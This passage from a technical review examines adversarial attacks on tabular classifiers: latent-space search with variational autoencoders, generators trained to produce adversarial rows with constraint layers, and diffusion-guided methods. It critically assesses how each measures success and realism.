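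Results can change a great deal depending on which rows are counted. When Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked their bank model with TabPGD, 56.7% of the rows complied after repair, and 28.4% were both compliant and misclassified. If non-compliant rows count as failed attacks, the model's accuracy under attack is 71.6%. If only compliant rows count, it is 50%. The kernel-machine figures are therefore not comparable with those of the two earlier studies.

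The balance between classes also affects the bank results. In the data that Ben-Tov and colleagues used, about 88% of the clients did not buy the product. A model that always predicted "no" would score about 88% under any attack, so KRR's steady 86% may partly reflect a tendency to predict "no". On Adult, about 75% of people are in the lower income group, so KRR's 72.4% without an attack is worse than always predicting that group, and its results there are weak evidence about kernel machines in general.

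CaFA also depends on gradients, so a model with misleading gradients can look more robust than it is. The study checked for this on images with a gradient-free attack and found a serious problem in one type of kernel model, which it did not test on tabular data. It reports no such check for the tabular models.

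## Searching the latent space of an autoencoder

A generative model can keep an attack close to real data without a list of mined rules. One such model, the autoencoder, consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a row into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the row from the code. An attacker can change the code and decode it to get an altered row. Changing one number in the code usually changes several columns together, ideally in the ways they vary together in real data.

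### How a variational autoencoder handles mixed data

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, designed an attack around a variational autoencoder (VAE), which gives each row a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single one. The encoder first replaces each category with an embedding, a short vector of numbers that the model learns during training. Numerical columns pass through separate layers. Further layers combine the two parts and output a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate of the code, which has eight or 16 coordinates depending on the dataset. During training, the model draws a code from this Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

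z = μ + σ · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The decoder turns z into one number for each numerical column and a set of probabilities for each categorical column. The finished row takes the most probable category, so if the decoder gives TCP a probability of 0.9 and UDP 0.1, the row contains TCP.

Every decoded row therefore has exactly one valid category per categorical column. Numerical columns are not constrained to valid values, so the decoder can return a packet count of 3.4 or a slightly negative duration.

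### The training loss

The VAE of He and colleagues learns by minimising

‖x_num − x̂_num‖² + CE(x_cat, x̂_cat) + β · KL + α · CE(y, h(z)),

where x̂ is the rebuilt row.

- The first term adds up the squared errors in the numerical columns.
- CE(x_cat, x̂_cat) is the cross-entropy of the categorical columns, which is −ln p for each column if the decoder gives the correct category probability p. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3.
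- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the row's cloud of codes and a standard Gaussian. Each coordinate contributes ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1), which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. This term pulls all the clouds towards the same centre and stops them from shrinking to points, so nearby codes have to decode to similar rows. Its weight β ranges from 0.0001 to 0.01.
- The last term is the error of a small extra network h that predicts the row's label y from its code. With α = 1, it pushes the codes of different classes apart. The attack itself does not use h.

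Dropping the last term increased the error in the numerical columns on all six datasets in the study and barely affected the categorical ones.

### Earlier searches with learned codes

Latent-space attacks began with images. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether ordinary adversarial images leave the data manifold. One dataset consisted of letters that a known program had shifted, stretched and rotated, so they knew exactly which images were possible. For an ordinary adversarial image, the nearest possible image was almost always the unaltered original, which means the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. They then used gradients to search the latent space, allowing each coordinate to change by at most 0.3. This produced misclassified images that looked like real variations, such as an "8" without its tail,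 though these were much harder to find.

A change in latent space can also alter what the image shows. If a "5" becomes a "6", a classifier that predicts "6" is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore required the original label to remain the most probable under the true data distribution, and approximated this by training a separate generative model for each class. They acknowledge that the learned decoders sometimes produced images off the true manifold, such as a misshapen "A".

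*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) uses latent search to generate counterfactual explanations for tables. These tell people what they could change to get a different decision, such as how much debt to repay before a bank would approve their loan. The VAE treats features such as age as fixed and decodes only the others. Each column has a distribution suited to its type, such as a log-normal for income, which is always positive, and a Poisson for the number of open loans. The search needs only the classifier's predictions. It tries random codes in widening rings around the original input's code and stops when the prediction changes or the search leaves the range of the training codes.

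In a test with three clusters of points, two earlier methods changed a single feature and suggested points in a corner that contained no data. Most of latent search's suggestions fell inside the clusters. On a table of borrowers, latent search beat the other methods by up to 20 percentage points on a test for outliers, but its suggestions generally required larger changes.

The same search can produce counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, but the new prediction should be correct for a counterfactual explanation and must be wrong for an adversarial example. For instance, an applicant who follows a counterfactual explanation's advice to repay a debt really is a better risk. Because He and colleagues train one VAE for all classes, rather than one per class as Stutz and colleagues did, some of their altered rows may truly belong to the class the classifier assigns and so not be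 adversarial.

*Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy et al., 2020) uses a trained encoder without a decoder. It defines a row as consistent if the row's probability, given its label, exceeds a threshold. Since that probability is hard to calculate, the attack adds a penalty for the distance between the encoder's codes for the original and altered rows. The attack changes the columns directly, starting with the most influential one that an attacker could alter, and then moves each value to one that its column allows.

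The last step treats columns separately, so it could still leave a person's year of birth after their year of death. The penalty may not prevent this either. The encoder learns to place rows with the same label close together, so distance between codes mostly reflects what matters for the prediction. It also compresses the 52 features of a loan table into four numbers, and an impossible row can easily have nearly the same code as a possible one.

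On tables of loans, intensive-care patients and Airbnb listings, the attack fooled the neural network built on the encoder for 94% to 99.8% of rows, changing an average of 2.3 to 5.3 features. The same altered rows fooled separate tree-based models 14% to 38% of the time. This rose to 30% to 61% when the attack chose features by their importance in the tree model. Mathov and colleagues left to future work how to measure whether the attack preserves relations between features, so these rates do not measure how many altered rows could occur in real data.

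### The attack of He and colleagues

The attack starts by encoding the row and taking the mean μ as its code z, without the random noise. It adds a change δ, initially zero, decodes z + δ into an altered row x̂, and gives x̂ to the classifier. It then uses gradient descent to adjust δ and repeats, for up to 300 updates, to minimise

λ · max( Z_y(x̂) − max Z_i(x̂) + κ, 0 ) + ‖δ‖².

Z_y is the classifier's score for the correct class, and the inner maximum is the highest score among the other classes. Their difference is the correct class's margin. The experiments use κ = 0, so the first term is zero once another class scores at least as high as the correct one. The second term keeps the new code close to the old one.

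The two terms can balance before the prediction changes. Suppose λ = 1 and the margin falls by 1 for each unit of latent distance. From a margin of 0.4, the attack reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.16. From a margin of 0.8, reaching the boundary would give a loss of 0.64, but stopping at a distance of 0.5 gives 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so the attack stops there and fails, even though a misclassified row lies a little further on.

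Results on Adult, the census table, fit this pattern. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% and the average latent distance from 0.45 to 0.85. The main experiments kept λ at 1 for every row, so adjusting it for each row might produce more adversarial examples.

The attack needs gradients through both the classifier and the decoder, so it cannot run directly on ordinary decision trees. He and colleagues tested three differentiable classifiers: a plain neural network, a soft decision tree, and TabTransformer. A soft decision tree replaces yes-or-no splits with gradual ones, and TabTransformer uses the attention mechanism of language models to relate features to one another.

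### Outlier rate and In-Distribution Success Rate

The usual measures of an attack do not capture whether the features of an altered row fit together, a gap that Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing key challenges of adversarial attacks and defenses in the tabular domain*, also point out. He and colleagues therefore report three figures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked rows that the classifier labels incorrectly after the change. The outlier rate is the share whose new codes lie unusually far from the training codes, measured by the Mahalanobis distance:

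MD = √( (z + δ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z + δ − m) ).

Here m is the mean of the training codes and Σ is their covariance matrix, so the distance accounts for how much the codes vary in each direction.

If the codes follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, and 5% of ordinary codes exceed its 95th percentile, which is 15.5 for eight coordinates and 26.3 for 16. The published formula compares this percentile with the unsquared distance, whose matching limits would be the square roots, 3.9 and 5.1. If the experiments followed the formula as printed, a code counted as an outlier only if it lay four or five times as far out as intended.

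The third figure, the In-Distribution Success Rate (IDSR), combines the other two:

IDSR = success rate × (1 − outlier rate).

This product equals the share of rows that are both misclassified and not outliers only if the two outcomes are independent. Suppose 50 of 100 altered rows are misclassified and 50 are outliers. The IDSR is 25%, but the true share could be anywhere from 0% (if all the misclassified rows are outliers) to 50% (if none are). Larger changes to a row probably make both outcomes more likely, in which case the IDSR is too high. The feasible success rate of Ben-Tov and colleagues avoids this problem because it counts the rows that meet both conditions.

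### Results on six datasets

He and colleagues compared their attack with PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which both change the row directly. FGSM takes one large step instead of PGD's several small ones. They also adapted two latent attacks from work on images. PGD-VAE runs PGD on the code. DeltaZ, which works only for two classes, multiplies each coordinate of the code by a factor meant to flip its sign. Most tests used about 500 rows.

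The table shows the results for the plain neural network. Each cell gives the success rate, outlier rate and IDSR, in per cent.

| Dataset | PGD | PGD-VAE | DeltaZ | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 95.8 / 78.2 / 20.8 | 59.2 / 79.4 / 12.2 | 73.4 / 31.9 / 50.0 | 51.0 / 16.5 / 42.6 |
| Phishing | 96.8 / 100 / 0 | 93.0 / 77.4 / 21.0 | 82.6 / 3.6 / 79.6 | 98.0 / 17.8 / 80.6 |
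| German (credit) | 89.5 / 21.3 / 70.4 | 18.1 / 7.4 / 16.8 | 8.1 / 0 / 8.1 | 9.4 / 0 / 9.4 |
| Electricity (prices) | 62.6 / 0 / 62.6 | 73.2 / 9.3 / 66.4 | 65.8 / 1.8 / 64.6 | 80.2 / 3.0 / 77.8 |
| PenDigits (handwriting) | 85.4 / 0.5 / 85.0 | 66.0 / 6.4 / 61.8 | n/a | 90.8 / 5.5 / 85.8 |
| Covertype (forests) | 95.0 / 100 / 0 | 85.1 / 46.3 / 45.7 | n/a | 88.7 / 36.1 / 56.7 |

FGSM followed much the same pattern as PGD, except on the German data, where 78% of FGSM's rows were outliers. Across the three classifiers and six datasets, the new attack had the highest IDSR in 11 of 18 cases. In the other seven, it came second among the latent attacks. PGD beat all the latent attacks on the German data with every classifier, and on PenDigits with the soft decision tree, where PGD's IDSR was 84.8% and the new attack's was 51.4%.

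The comparison with PGD and FGSM is less favourable to latent search than it appears. Both attacks could change a feature by up to half its range, according to the paper, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed only one-thirtieth in their main experiments. Such large changes are likely to produce outliers, and a smaller limit might have given PGD a lower success rate but a higher IDSR. Unlike the repair methods, neither baseline accounted for relations between features.

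The outlier test also favours the latent attacks, because it measures distance in the latent space of the VAE that generates their rows. The new attack explicitly keeps its changes small in that space. PGD and FGSM don't use the VAE to make their rows, which are only encoded into that space for the test.

### Reconstruction, training data and other generators

A latent attack depends on how accurately the decoder rebuilds a row. The next table shows two measures of this accuracy for unaltered rows. R² is the share of the variation in numerical columns that the rebuilt rows preserve.

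| Dataset | Rows in dataset | R², numerical columns | Categories rebuilt correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 0.97 | 98.6% |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 0.83 | 95.5% |
| German | 1,000 | 0.79 | 73.9% |
| Electricity | 45,312 | 0.94 | 99.9% |
| PenDigits | 10,992 | 0.94 | no categories |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 0.97 | more than 99.9% |

He et al. attribute the poor results on the German data to its small size, about 800 training rows. This is plausible, but the datasets they compare also differ in other ways. For example, PenDigits has no categorical columns to reconstruct, and nearly all the categorical columns in the phishing data have only two values. Training the VAE on random subsets of one large table would isolate the effect of sample size.

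He and colleagues also compared the VAE with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates rows and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. On three datasets, the GAN rebuilt numerical columns less accurately, with an R² between 0.45 and 0.87, and it rebuilt only 11.6% of the categories correctly on Adult. However, an ordinary GAN has no encoder, so it is poorly suited to rebuilding a given row, and they did not use it for attacks. Reconstruction matters less for generators trained to produce adversarial rows directly.

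### Why latent attacks change many columns

On Adult, the attack changed an average of 4.66 of the 12 features. He and colleagues tried to lower this number in three ways:

- A smooth approximation to the number of changed features, added to the loss as a penalty, had almost no effect. At the highest weight, the average rose to 4.88.
- A penalty on the total size of the changes cut the success rate from 51% to 29% at its highest weight but lowered the average only to 4.55 features.
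- Undoing unnecessary changes after the attack reduced the number of changed features for only one combination of dataset and classifier.

He and colleagues argue that the penalties failed because the code mixes features, so changing one coordinate affects several columns. The decoder's numerical output may also contribute. Adult has four numerical features, and a decoder rarely reproduces a number exactly, so all four may count as changed in almost every row. The average number of changed features was above four in every test, which would leave less than one changed category per row for the penalties to remove.

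The attack also stops as soon as a row crosses the decision boundary, so undoing even a minor change can restore the correct prediction. This may be why the third approach rarely worked.

### Reconstruction error without an attack

He and colleagues describe their altered rows as staying on the data manifold. However, a small latent distance does not guarantee a small change to the row, because the decoder can reconstruct a row incorrectly even if δ = 0. The phishing table has 29 categorical columns, and the autoencoder reconstructs 95.5% of categories correctly, so a rebuilt page has on average 1.3 wrong categories before the attack changes anything. A rebuilt German loan file has nearly three wrong categories out of 11.

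Reconstruction errors can also count as successful attacks. If the classifier mislabels the rebuilt row at δ = 0, the loss is already zero, and the attack ends before changing the latent code. He and colleagues tested whether rebuilt rows preserve the information needed for prediction, and found that classifiers trained on them lost at most 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. But a classifier trained on rebuilt rows can adapt to the decoder's errors. Running the attacked classifier on rows rebuilt with δ = 0 would show how much of the success rate comes from reconstruction alone.

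### Latent regions without training data

The decoder returns a row for any code, including codes far from those of real rows. The KL term draws the codes into one cloud, which should leave few gaps, but its weight is small and the classification term pulls the classes apart. In a two-dimensional plot of the phishing codes, legitimate and malicious pages form distinct clusters. An attack that tries to change the predicted class is likely to move into the gap between them, where the decoder had few or no training examples.

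The outlier test can miss a code that is far from the codes of all real rows. Suppose each code has one coordinate, and half the training rows have codes close to −2 and half have codes close to 2. The mean is 0, so a code of 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero and gets the best possible score, although no real row has a code nearby. The range check of Pawelczyk and colleagues would also accept it, because 0 lies between the smallest and largest training codes.

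A latent code may also have too many dimensions to restrict the attack much. The VAE for the electricity table uses eight latent coordinates for eight features, so it doesn't compress the data. Its decoder may therefore be able to produce almost any combination of values, including impossible ones.

### Smooth decoders and exact rules

A neural decoder's numerical outputs change gradually as the code moves, while many rules in tabular data hold exactly or not at all. In the bank-marketing data, a client has no previous contacts if and only if the outcome of the previous campaign is "unknown". The made-up table below shows a code moving from a client the bank never contacted to one it contacted once, without success.

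| Share of the path | Decoded contacts | After rounding | Probability of "unknown" | Outcome in the row | Follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 0 | 0.98 | unknown | yes |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.75 | unknown | yes |
| 55% | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | unknown | no |
| 70% | 0.7 | 1 | 0.30 | failure | yes |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.02 | failure | yes |

Both ends of the path are real clients, but the two columns switch at slightly different points along it, and between those points they contradict each other. The training loss adds up the errors column by column, so it has no term that makes the columns switch together. Arithmetic rules have the same problem. If a loan file's total should equal the sum of its parts, a discrepancy of one dollar breaks the rule but barely changes the loss.

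Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise observe that generative models for tables often capture complex dependencies between features poorly. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to correlations that ignore which feature determines the other. Income determines the tax bracket, for example.

### Passing the outlier test and being possible

The outlier test checks only the code z + δ, not the decoded row, so it would accept the contradictory bank client if the code was ordinary. Re-encoding the decoded row and testing the new code would catch some errors. But the encoder compresses the 86 phishing features into 16 numbers, so many different rows, including impossible ones, share almost the same code. A low outlier rate is therefore weak evidence that the altered rows are possible.

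The limits can also be too strict. With the intended threshold, the test would flag about 5% of ordinary rows if their codes were Gaussian, and rare but genuine rows are the most likely to be flagged. The decoder may also be unable to produce such rows. If DNS over TCP makes up one flow in 10,000, it contributes almost nothing to the average training loss, and the decoder can learn to return UDP for every DNS flow. A latent attack would then never produce DNS over TCP.

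## Training generative models to produce adversarial rows

Latent search has to start again for every row. An attacker can instead train a generative model once and then use it to alter each real row in a single pass. The 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues calls such attacks learning-based and notes that they need a lot of data but are fast after training. This speed is most valuable for adversarial training.

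Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, adapted four tabular generators to produce adversarial rows. Such generators often produce rows that break known rules, so the researchers also added a layer that enforces human-written rules.

### From generator to attacker

An ordinary GAN trains its two networks, the generator G and the discriminator D, against each other on

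min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where z is random noise, x is a real row, D gives the probability that a row is real, and E is an average. The adversarial version of G receives a real row x in place of the noise and outputs x + δ. It learns by minimising

L_gen − α · L_adv + β · L_pert.

- L_gen is the generator's usual loss. In a GAN, it falls as the output becomes harder to distinguish from real rows.
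- L_adv is the attacked classifier's loss on the altered row. The minus sign rewards misclassification.
- L_pert is the size of the change, ‖δ‖.

The weights α and β balance the three aims, and the researchers tried values from 1 to 100 for each. No term checks a rule directly. The discriminator penalises an impossible row only if it has learned to recognise that kind of row as fake.

Dyrmishi and colleagues applied this loss to the following generators:

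| Generator | Original design | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN | GAN trained to reduce the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data; not designed for tables | none |
| TableGAN | GAN with an extra classifier that learns how the label relates to the other features | label classifier removed |
| CTGAN | GAN that generates rows for a chosen category, which helps it learn rare categories | loss for matching the chosen category removed |
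| TVAE | variational autoencoder for tables | none |

### How often generators break known rules

Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) introduced the added layer in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*. They first measured how often ordinary generators break rules, testing the same four models and GOGGLE, which learns a graph of the dependencies between columns. The rules came from the datasets' documentation or the researchers' own knowledge of the field. Most involve only two features, such as the rule that a patient's maximum haemoglobin level cannot be below the minimum.

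| Dataset | Rules | Generated rows that broke at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing pages) | 8 | 3% to 11% |
| WiDS (intensive-care patients) | 31 | 78% to 99.9% |
| LCLD (loans) | 4 | 4% to 100% |
| Heloc (credit lines) | 7 | 42% to 57% |
| FSP (faults in steel plates) | 4 | 64% to 74% |
| News (shares of articles) | 5 | 45% to 73% |

In 16 of the 30 tests, most of the generated rows were impossible. The number of rules only partly explains this, since FSP has just four. *Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Long, Xu and Brintrup, 2025) reports similar failures in industrial data, where generators often broke the order of events, arithmetic relations and geographical hierarchies.

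Discarding the impossible rows is a poor remedy. If 99.9% of generated rows break a rule, the generator has to produce about 1,000 to get one valid row, and the valid rows may not represent the data well.

### The constraint layer

The layer of Stoian and colleagues changes the generator's output until it satisfies a list of linear inequalities, each of the form

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b ≥ 0.

It processes the features in a fixed order. For each one, it uses the inequalities and the features already fixed to calculate a lower limit lb and an upper limit ub, then moves the value to the nearer limit if it falls outside them:

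new xᵢ = min( max(xᵢ, lbᵢ), ubᵢ ).

Suppose a table of patients has two rules: the maximum haemoglobin level must be at least the minimum, and the minimum must be above 5. Suppose also that the layer fixes the maximum first. If it checked only the rules that limit the maximum directly, it could accept a maximum of 3, which would leave no valid value for the minimum. The layer therefore combines the two rules in advance to derive a third, that the maximum must also be above 5.

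| Generated maximum, minimum | Permitted maximum | New maximum | Permitted minimum | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6 | above 5 | 7 | above 5, up to 7 | 6 |
| 7, 3 | above 5 | 7 | above 5, up to 7 | 5.1 |
| 3, 3 | above 5 | 5.1 | above 5, up to 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 6, 9 | above 5 | 6 | above 5, up to 6 | 6 |

There is no smallest number above 5, so the example uses a step of 0.1. The real layer uses the smallest positive number the computer can represent.

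The order of the features affects the result. In the last row of the table, fixing the minimum first would keep the 9 and raise the maximum to 9. Neither this repair nor the one in the table gives the nearest valid row, which has 7.5 in both columns and is 2.1 away from the original, while the two repairs are each 3 away. If an attack limits distance, the layer may therefore push a row past the limit when another repair would have kept it within. Stoian and colleagues recommend an order that protects the features the generator already models well, but the attack study used a random order.

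Stoian and colleagues prove that the layer outputs only rows that satisfy all the inequalities, and that it leaves rows that already satisfy them unchanged. In their tests, the violation rate fell to zero for all five generators and all six datasets. Including the layer during training usually made the generated data more useful for training classifiers, with an average gain of up to 6.5 percentage points in F1-score (which combines precision and recall). Adding it only after training made little difference to usefulness. The layer added at most 0.27 seconds to the time needed to generate 1,000 rows, although the number of combined rules grows exponentially in the worst case.

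The layer cannot discover rules. People supplied every inequality in these experiments, and without those inequalities, the generators did not consistently produce valid rows.

### Rules with alternatives and rules from language models

Linear inequalities permit a single interval for each feature, once the earlier features are fixed. A rule with "if" or "or" can leave a gap. For example, a rule might require houses in some zip codes to cost more than $400,000 but allow lower prices elsewhere. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, built a second layer that handles such rules by calculating several permitted intervals and moving a value to the nearest end of one of them.

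Stoian and Giunchiglia compared the new layer with the original on five datasets. The original could enforce only the linear rules, so its rows could still break the others. On the house-price data, 3% to 100% of them did, depending on the generator. The new layer removed all the violations. Stoian and Giunchiglia also tested discarding invalid rows, which made the data less useful by each of their three measures in 17 of 20 comparisons. On the house-price data, this method yielded no rows in 24 hours because every row from the unconstrained generators was invalid.

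The rules can come from language models instead of people. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) uses language models to propose equations, inequalities and rules about categories from column descriptions and 100 sample rows. A program then tests each proposal on the whole table and accepts it if at most 0.5% of the relevant rows break it. If a proposal fails, the language model receives up to 20 of the rows that broke it and gets up to three attempts to revise it.

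A separate program repairs the output of an unchanged generator, and in the tests it removed every measured violation of the accepted rules. It corrects equations before inequalities, since recalculating a total at the end could push that total past a limit. The result does not cover true rules that the language model never proposed. Rules about categories must also apply to at least 0.5% of rows, which excludes rules about rare cases. Zhao and colleagues used the method to generate data and did not test it in an attack.

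### Attack success

Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked three neural networks designed for tables, TorchRLN, VIME and TabTransformer, on the URL, WiDS, Heloc and FSP datasets. They tested each adversarial generator without the layer, with it added after training, and with it present throughout training. They also extended the layer to handle some if-then rules.

An altered row counted as a success if it changed the prediction, satisfied the constraints and stayed within a set distance of the original. The paper gives this distance as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, so it is unclear how strict the test was. The next table gives the percentage success rates against TorchRLN in the order no layer / layer added after training / layer during training.

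| Generator | URL | WiDS | Heloc | FSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no attack | 4 | 19 | 28 | 24 |
| WGAN | 73 / 73 / 52 | 3 / 7 / 17 | 31 / 93 / 46 | 30 / 70 / 73 |
| TableGAN | 14 / 14 / 9 | 3 / 17 / 12 | 15 / 28 / 9 | 8 / 28 / 27 |
| CTGAN | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 19 / 16 | 18 / 28 / 37 | 2 / 6 / 32 |
| TVAE | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 12 / 10 | 18 / 32 / 60 | 6 / 23 / 28 |

The first row is the baseline, because rows that the classifier already misclassifies appear to count as successes. Only WGAN, the one generator not designed for tabular data, beat the baseline by a wide margin on several datasets. No generator beat it on WiDS with any of the three classifiers.

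Some of the other scores probably reflect the classifier's existing errors. Against VIME, for example, CTGAN with the layer added after training scored 4%, 18%, 26% and 37% on the four datasets, close to VIME's error rates of 6%, 19%, 26% and 37% without an attack.

Across all three classifiers, adding the layer after training raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases, and training with the layer raised it in 37. For WGAN, neither option was consistently better.

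The study reports no separate violation rates, but the results imply a minimum. The layer leaves compliant rows unchanged, so if it is added to the same trained generator, any gain in success must come from rows that had broken a rule. On Heloc, adding it to WGAN raised success against TorchRLN from 31% to 93%, so at least 62% of WGAN's rows must have broken a rule before repair. On URL, adding the layer after training did not change the scores against TorchRLN, and CTGAN and TVAE stayed near zero. Their rows probably failed for another reason, such as lying too far from the originals.

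### Comparison with other attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared WGAN with C-PGD, CAPGD and the genetic algorithm MoEvA2, none of which uses a generator. All three had access to the same constraints. These are the success rates against TorchRLN:

| Dataset | WGAN, best version | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 73% | 94% | 83% | 86% |
| WiDS | 17% | 45% | 41% | 45% |
| Heloc | 93% | 27% | 32% | 99% |
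| FSP | 73% | 23% | 25% | 92% |

MoEvA2 had or tied for the highest rate in nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. WGAN came second on Heloc and FSP with every classifier, well ahead of the gradient attacks, but did badly on WiDS. The comparison favours WGAN slightly, because the researchers picked its best version separately for each combination after seeing the results.

Speed is therefore the main reason to use a generator. WGAN took at most 0.16 seconds to produce its adversarial rows for a dataset, while CTGAN and TVAE took about 29 seconds on WiDS. Training took between 24 seconds and 49 minutes, and including the layer made it up to 4.7 times as long. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not report times for the other three attacks, so the study does not show how much time a generator saves or how many rows an attacker would have to alter before the time saved exceeded the training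 time.

### Harpoon and the geometry of denoising

Diffusion models offer another way to enforce constraints, by steering each row while the model generates it. Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harpoon*, developed such a method for generating data. During training, a diffusion model adds noise ε to a real row x₀:

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. A neural network learns to predict the noise, and its prediction ε̂ gives an estimate of the clean row:

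x̂₀ = ( x_t − √(1 − a) · ε̂ ) / √a.

Shankar and colleagues prove that as the noise vanishes, this estimate approaches the orthogonal projection of x_t onto the data manifold, which is the point on the manifold nearest to x_t. For example, if every real row has equal values in its two columns, the manifold is a diagonal line, and a slightly noisy row of (5.1, 4.9) maps to (5, 5).

Harpoon's second theorem concerns guidance. Suppose the user wants the first column to be at least 6. Harpoon defines a loss that is zero if the estimated clean row meets this condition and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Moving the noisy row directly towards or away from the line does not change its projection, so the loss stays the same. The gradient therefore points along the line, and following it raises both columns together, towards (6, 6). Changing only the first column would give (6, 5), which is off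 the manifold.

The second theorem holds for any differentiable loss if the denoiser acts as an orthogonal projection. Harpoon alternates between removing some noise and taking a small step along the gradient of the loss, so a user can impose a new condition without retraining the model.

Both theorems assume that real rows lie on a smooth surface. Tables with categorical columns do not fit this assumption well, and the proof treats one-hot columns as if they could take values between 0 and 1. The first theorem also holds only as the noise approaches zero, while Harpoon guides the row at every noise level. To check the theory at higher noise levels, Shankar and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the estimated row on the Adult census data and found it stayed close to 90°. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost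 perpendicular too.

In the experiments, users asked for a range of values in one column, a particular category in another, or both. The table shows how often Harpoon's rows broke these conditions on the Adult, Default and Shoppers datasets.

| Condition | Adult | Default | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 3.1% | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| Category | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Range and category | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12.1% |
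| Range or category | 3.0% | 4.2% | 20.2% |

Two other generators broke the range condition in 74% to 97% of rows, but they treated the task as filling in missing values and had no way to target a range. They made no errors on category conditions, where they could insert the requested value. Unlike the constraint layer, Harpoon's guidance only makes compliance more likely. Its conditions also come from a user, so the experiments do not show whether the model had learned which combinations of values are possible.

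Shankar and colleagues tested Harpoon on these conditions and on filling in missing values, but not on attacks. A classifier's loss is differentiable too, so the same guidance could in principle steer rows towards misclassification.

### Diffusion models in attacks

*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* uses a diffusion model in attacks. Its method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps and a few denoising steps, which move the row back towards real data. After each denoising step, it also follows the gradient to reduce rule violations. CARDIFF was tested on loan data with supplied rules.

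| Attack | Model accuracy under attack | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

Each violation is a sum of squares, so a few rows with large violations can dominate these averages. The study also reports accuracy and violation separately, which leaves the feasible success rate unknown. Like the constraint layer, CARDIFF needs someone to supply the rules. Like C-PGD, it also needs a measure of how far a row violates each rule.

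*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) attacks intrusion detectors without explicit rules. It uses correlations to find features that are relatively independent of the others, and perturbs only those while a diffusion model denoises the flow. The method was slower than ordinary gradient attacks, but its altered flows were generally closer to real traffic in their overall distribution. They fooled the detectors less often before filtering, but usually did better once a filter had removed suspicious flows.

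Kumar and colleagues judged realism by measuring distances between distributions and inspecting some of the flows. Neither check shows that every flow is possible. For example, they classify the minimum packet lengths in the two directions as largely independent of the mean packet length. But even if the correlation is weak, the mean cannot be lower than both minimums in a flow with packets in both directions.

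## Limiting attacks by likelihood and by learned causal structure

Generative models keep altered rows realistic only indirectly. An attack can instead measure how unusual a change or an altered row is and reject anything above a set limit. Some of these measures use only the correlations between features, while others require a model of how each feature depends on the rest.

### Budgets shaped by covariance

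An ordinary distance limit treats every direction alike. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, raising both by 1 follows the usual pattern and raising one while lowering the other breaks it, but both changes have the same length. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replaced the usual limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω sets how much a change δ costs in each direction. One version uses the squared Mahalanobis distance as the cost:

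cost(δ) = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ≤ ε²,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. For two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, this is

(δ₁² + δ₂² − 1.8 δ₁δ₂) / 0.19.

Raising both features by 1 costs 0.2/0.19 = 1.05. Moving them by 1 in opposite directions costs 3.8/0.19 = 20.

Erdemir and colleagues prove that for Gaussian data, a limit on this measure sets a minimum probability density for the change δ, treated as a draw from a Gaussian centred on zero. The density of the altered row, however, also depends on where the row started. For example, a row at (1, −1), measured from the mean, is already unusual. Moving it to the mean has a measure of 20, even though the result is the most probable row of all.

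The researchers adversarially trained malware, credit and spam detectors on changes of the same average size, using either shaped or unshaped budgets. The shaped budgets gave better protection in all three domains. The most realistic test used EvadeML, an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects in real PDF files. An ordinary detector caught 11.1% of the altered malware. Training with an unshaped budget raised this to 87.4%, and training with a budget shaped by the covariance of benign files raised it to 92.9%.

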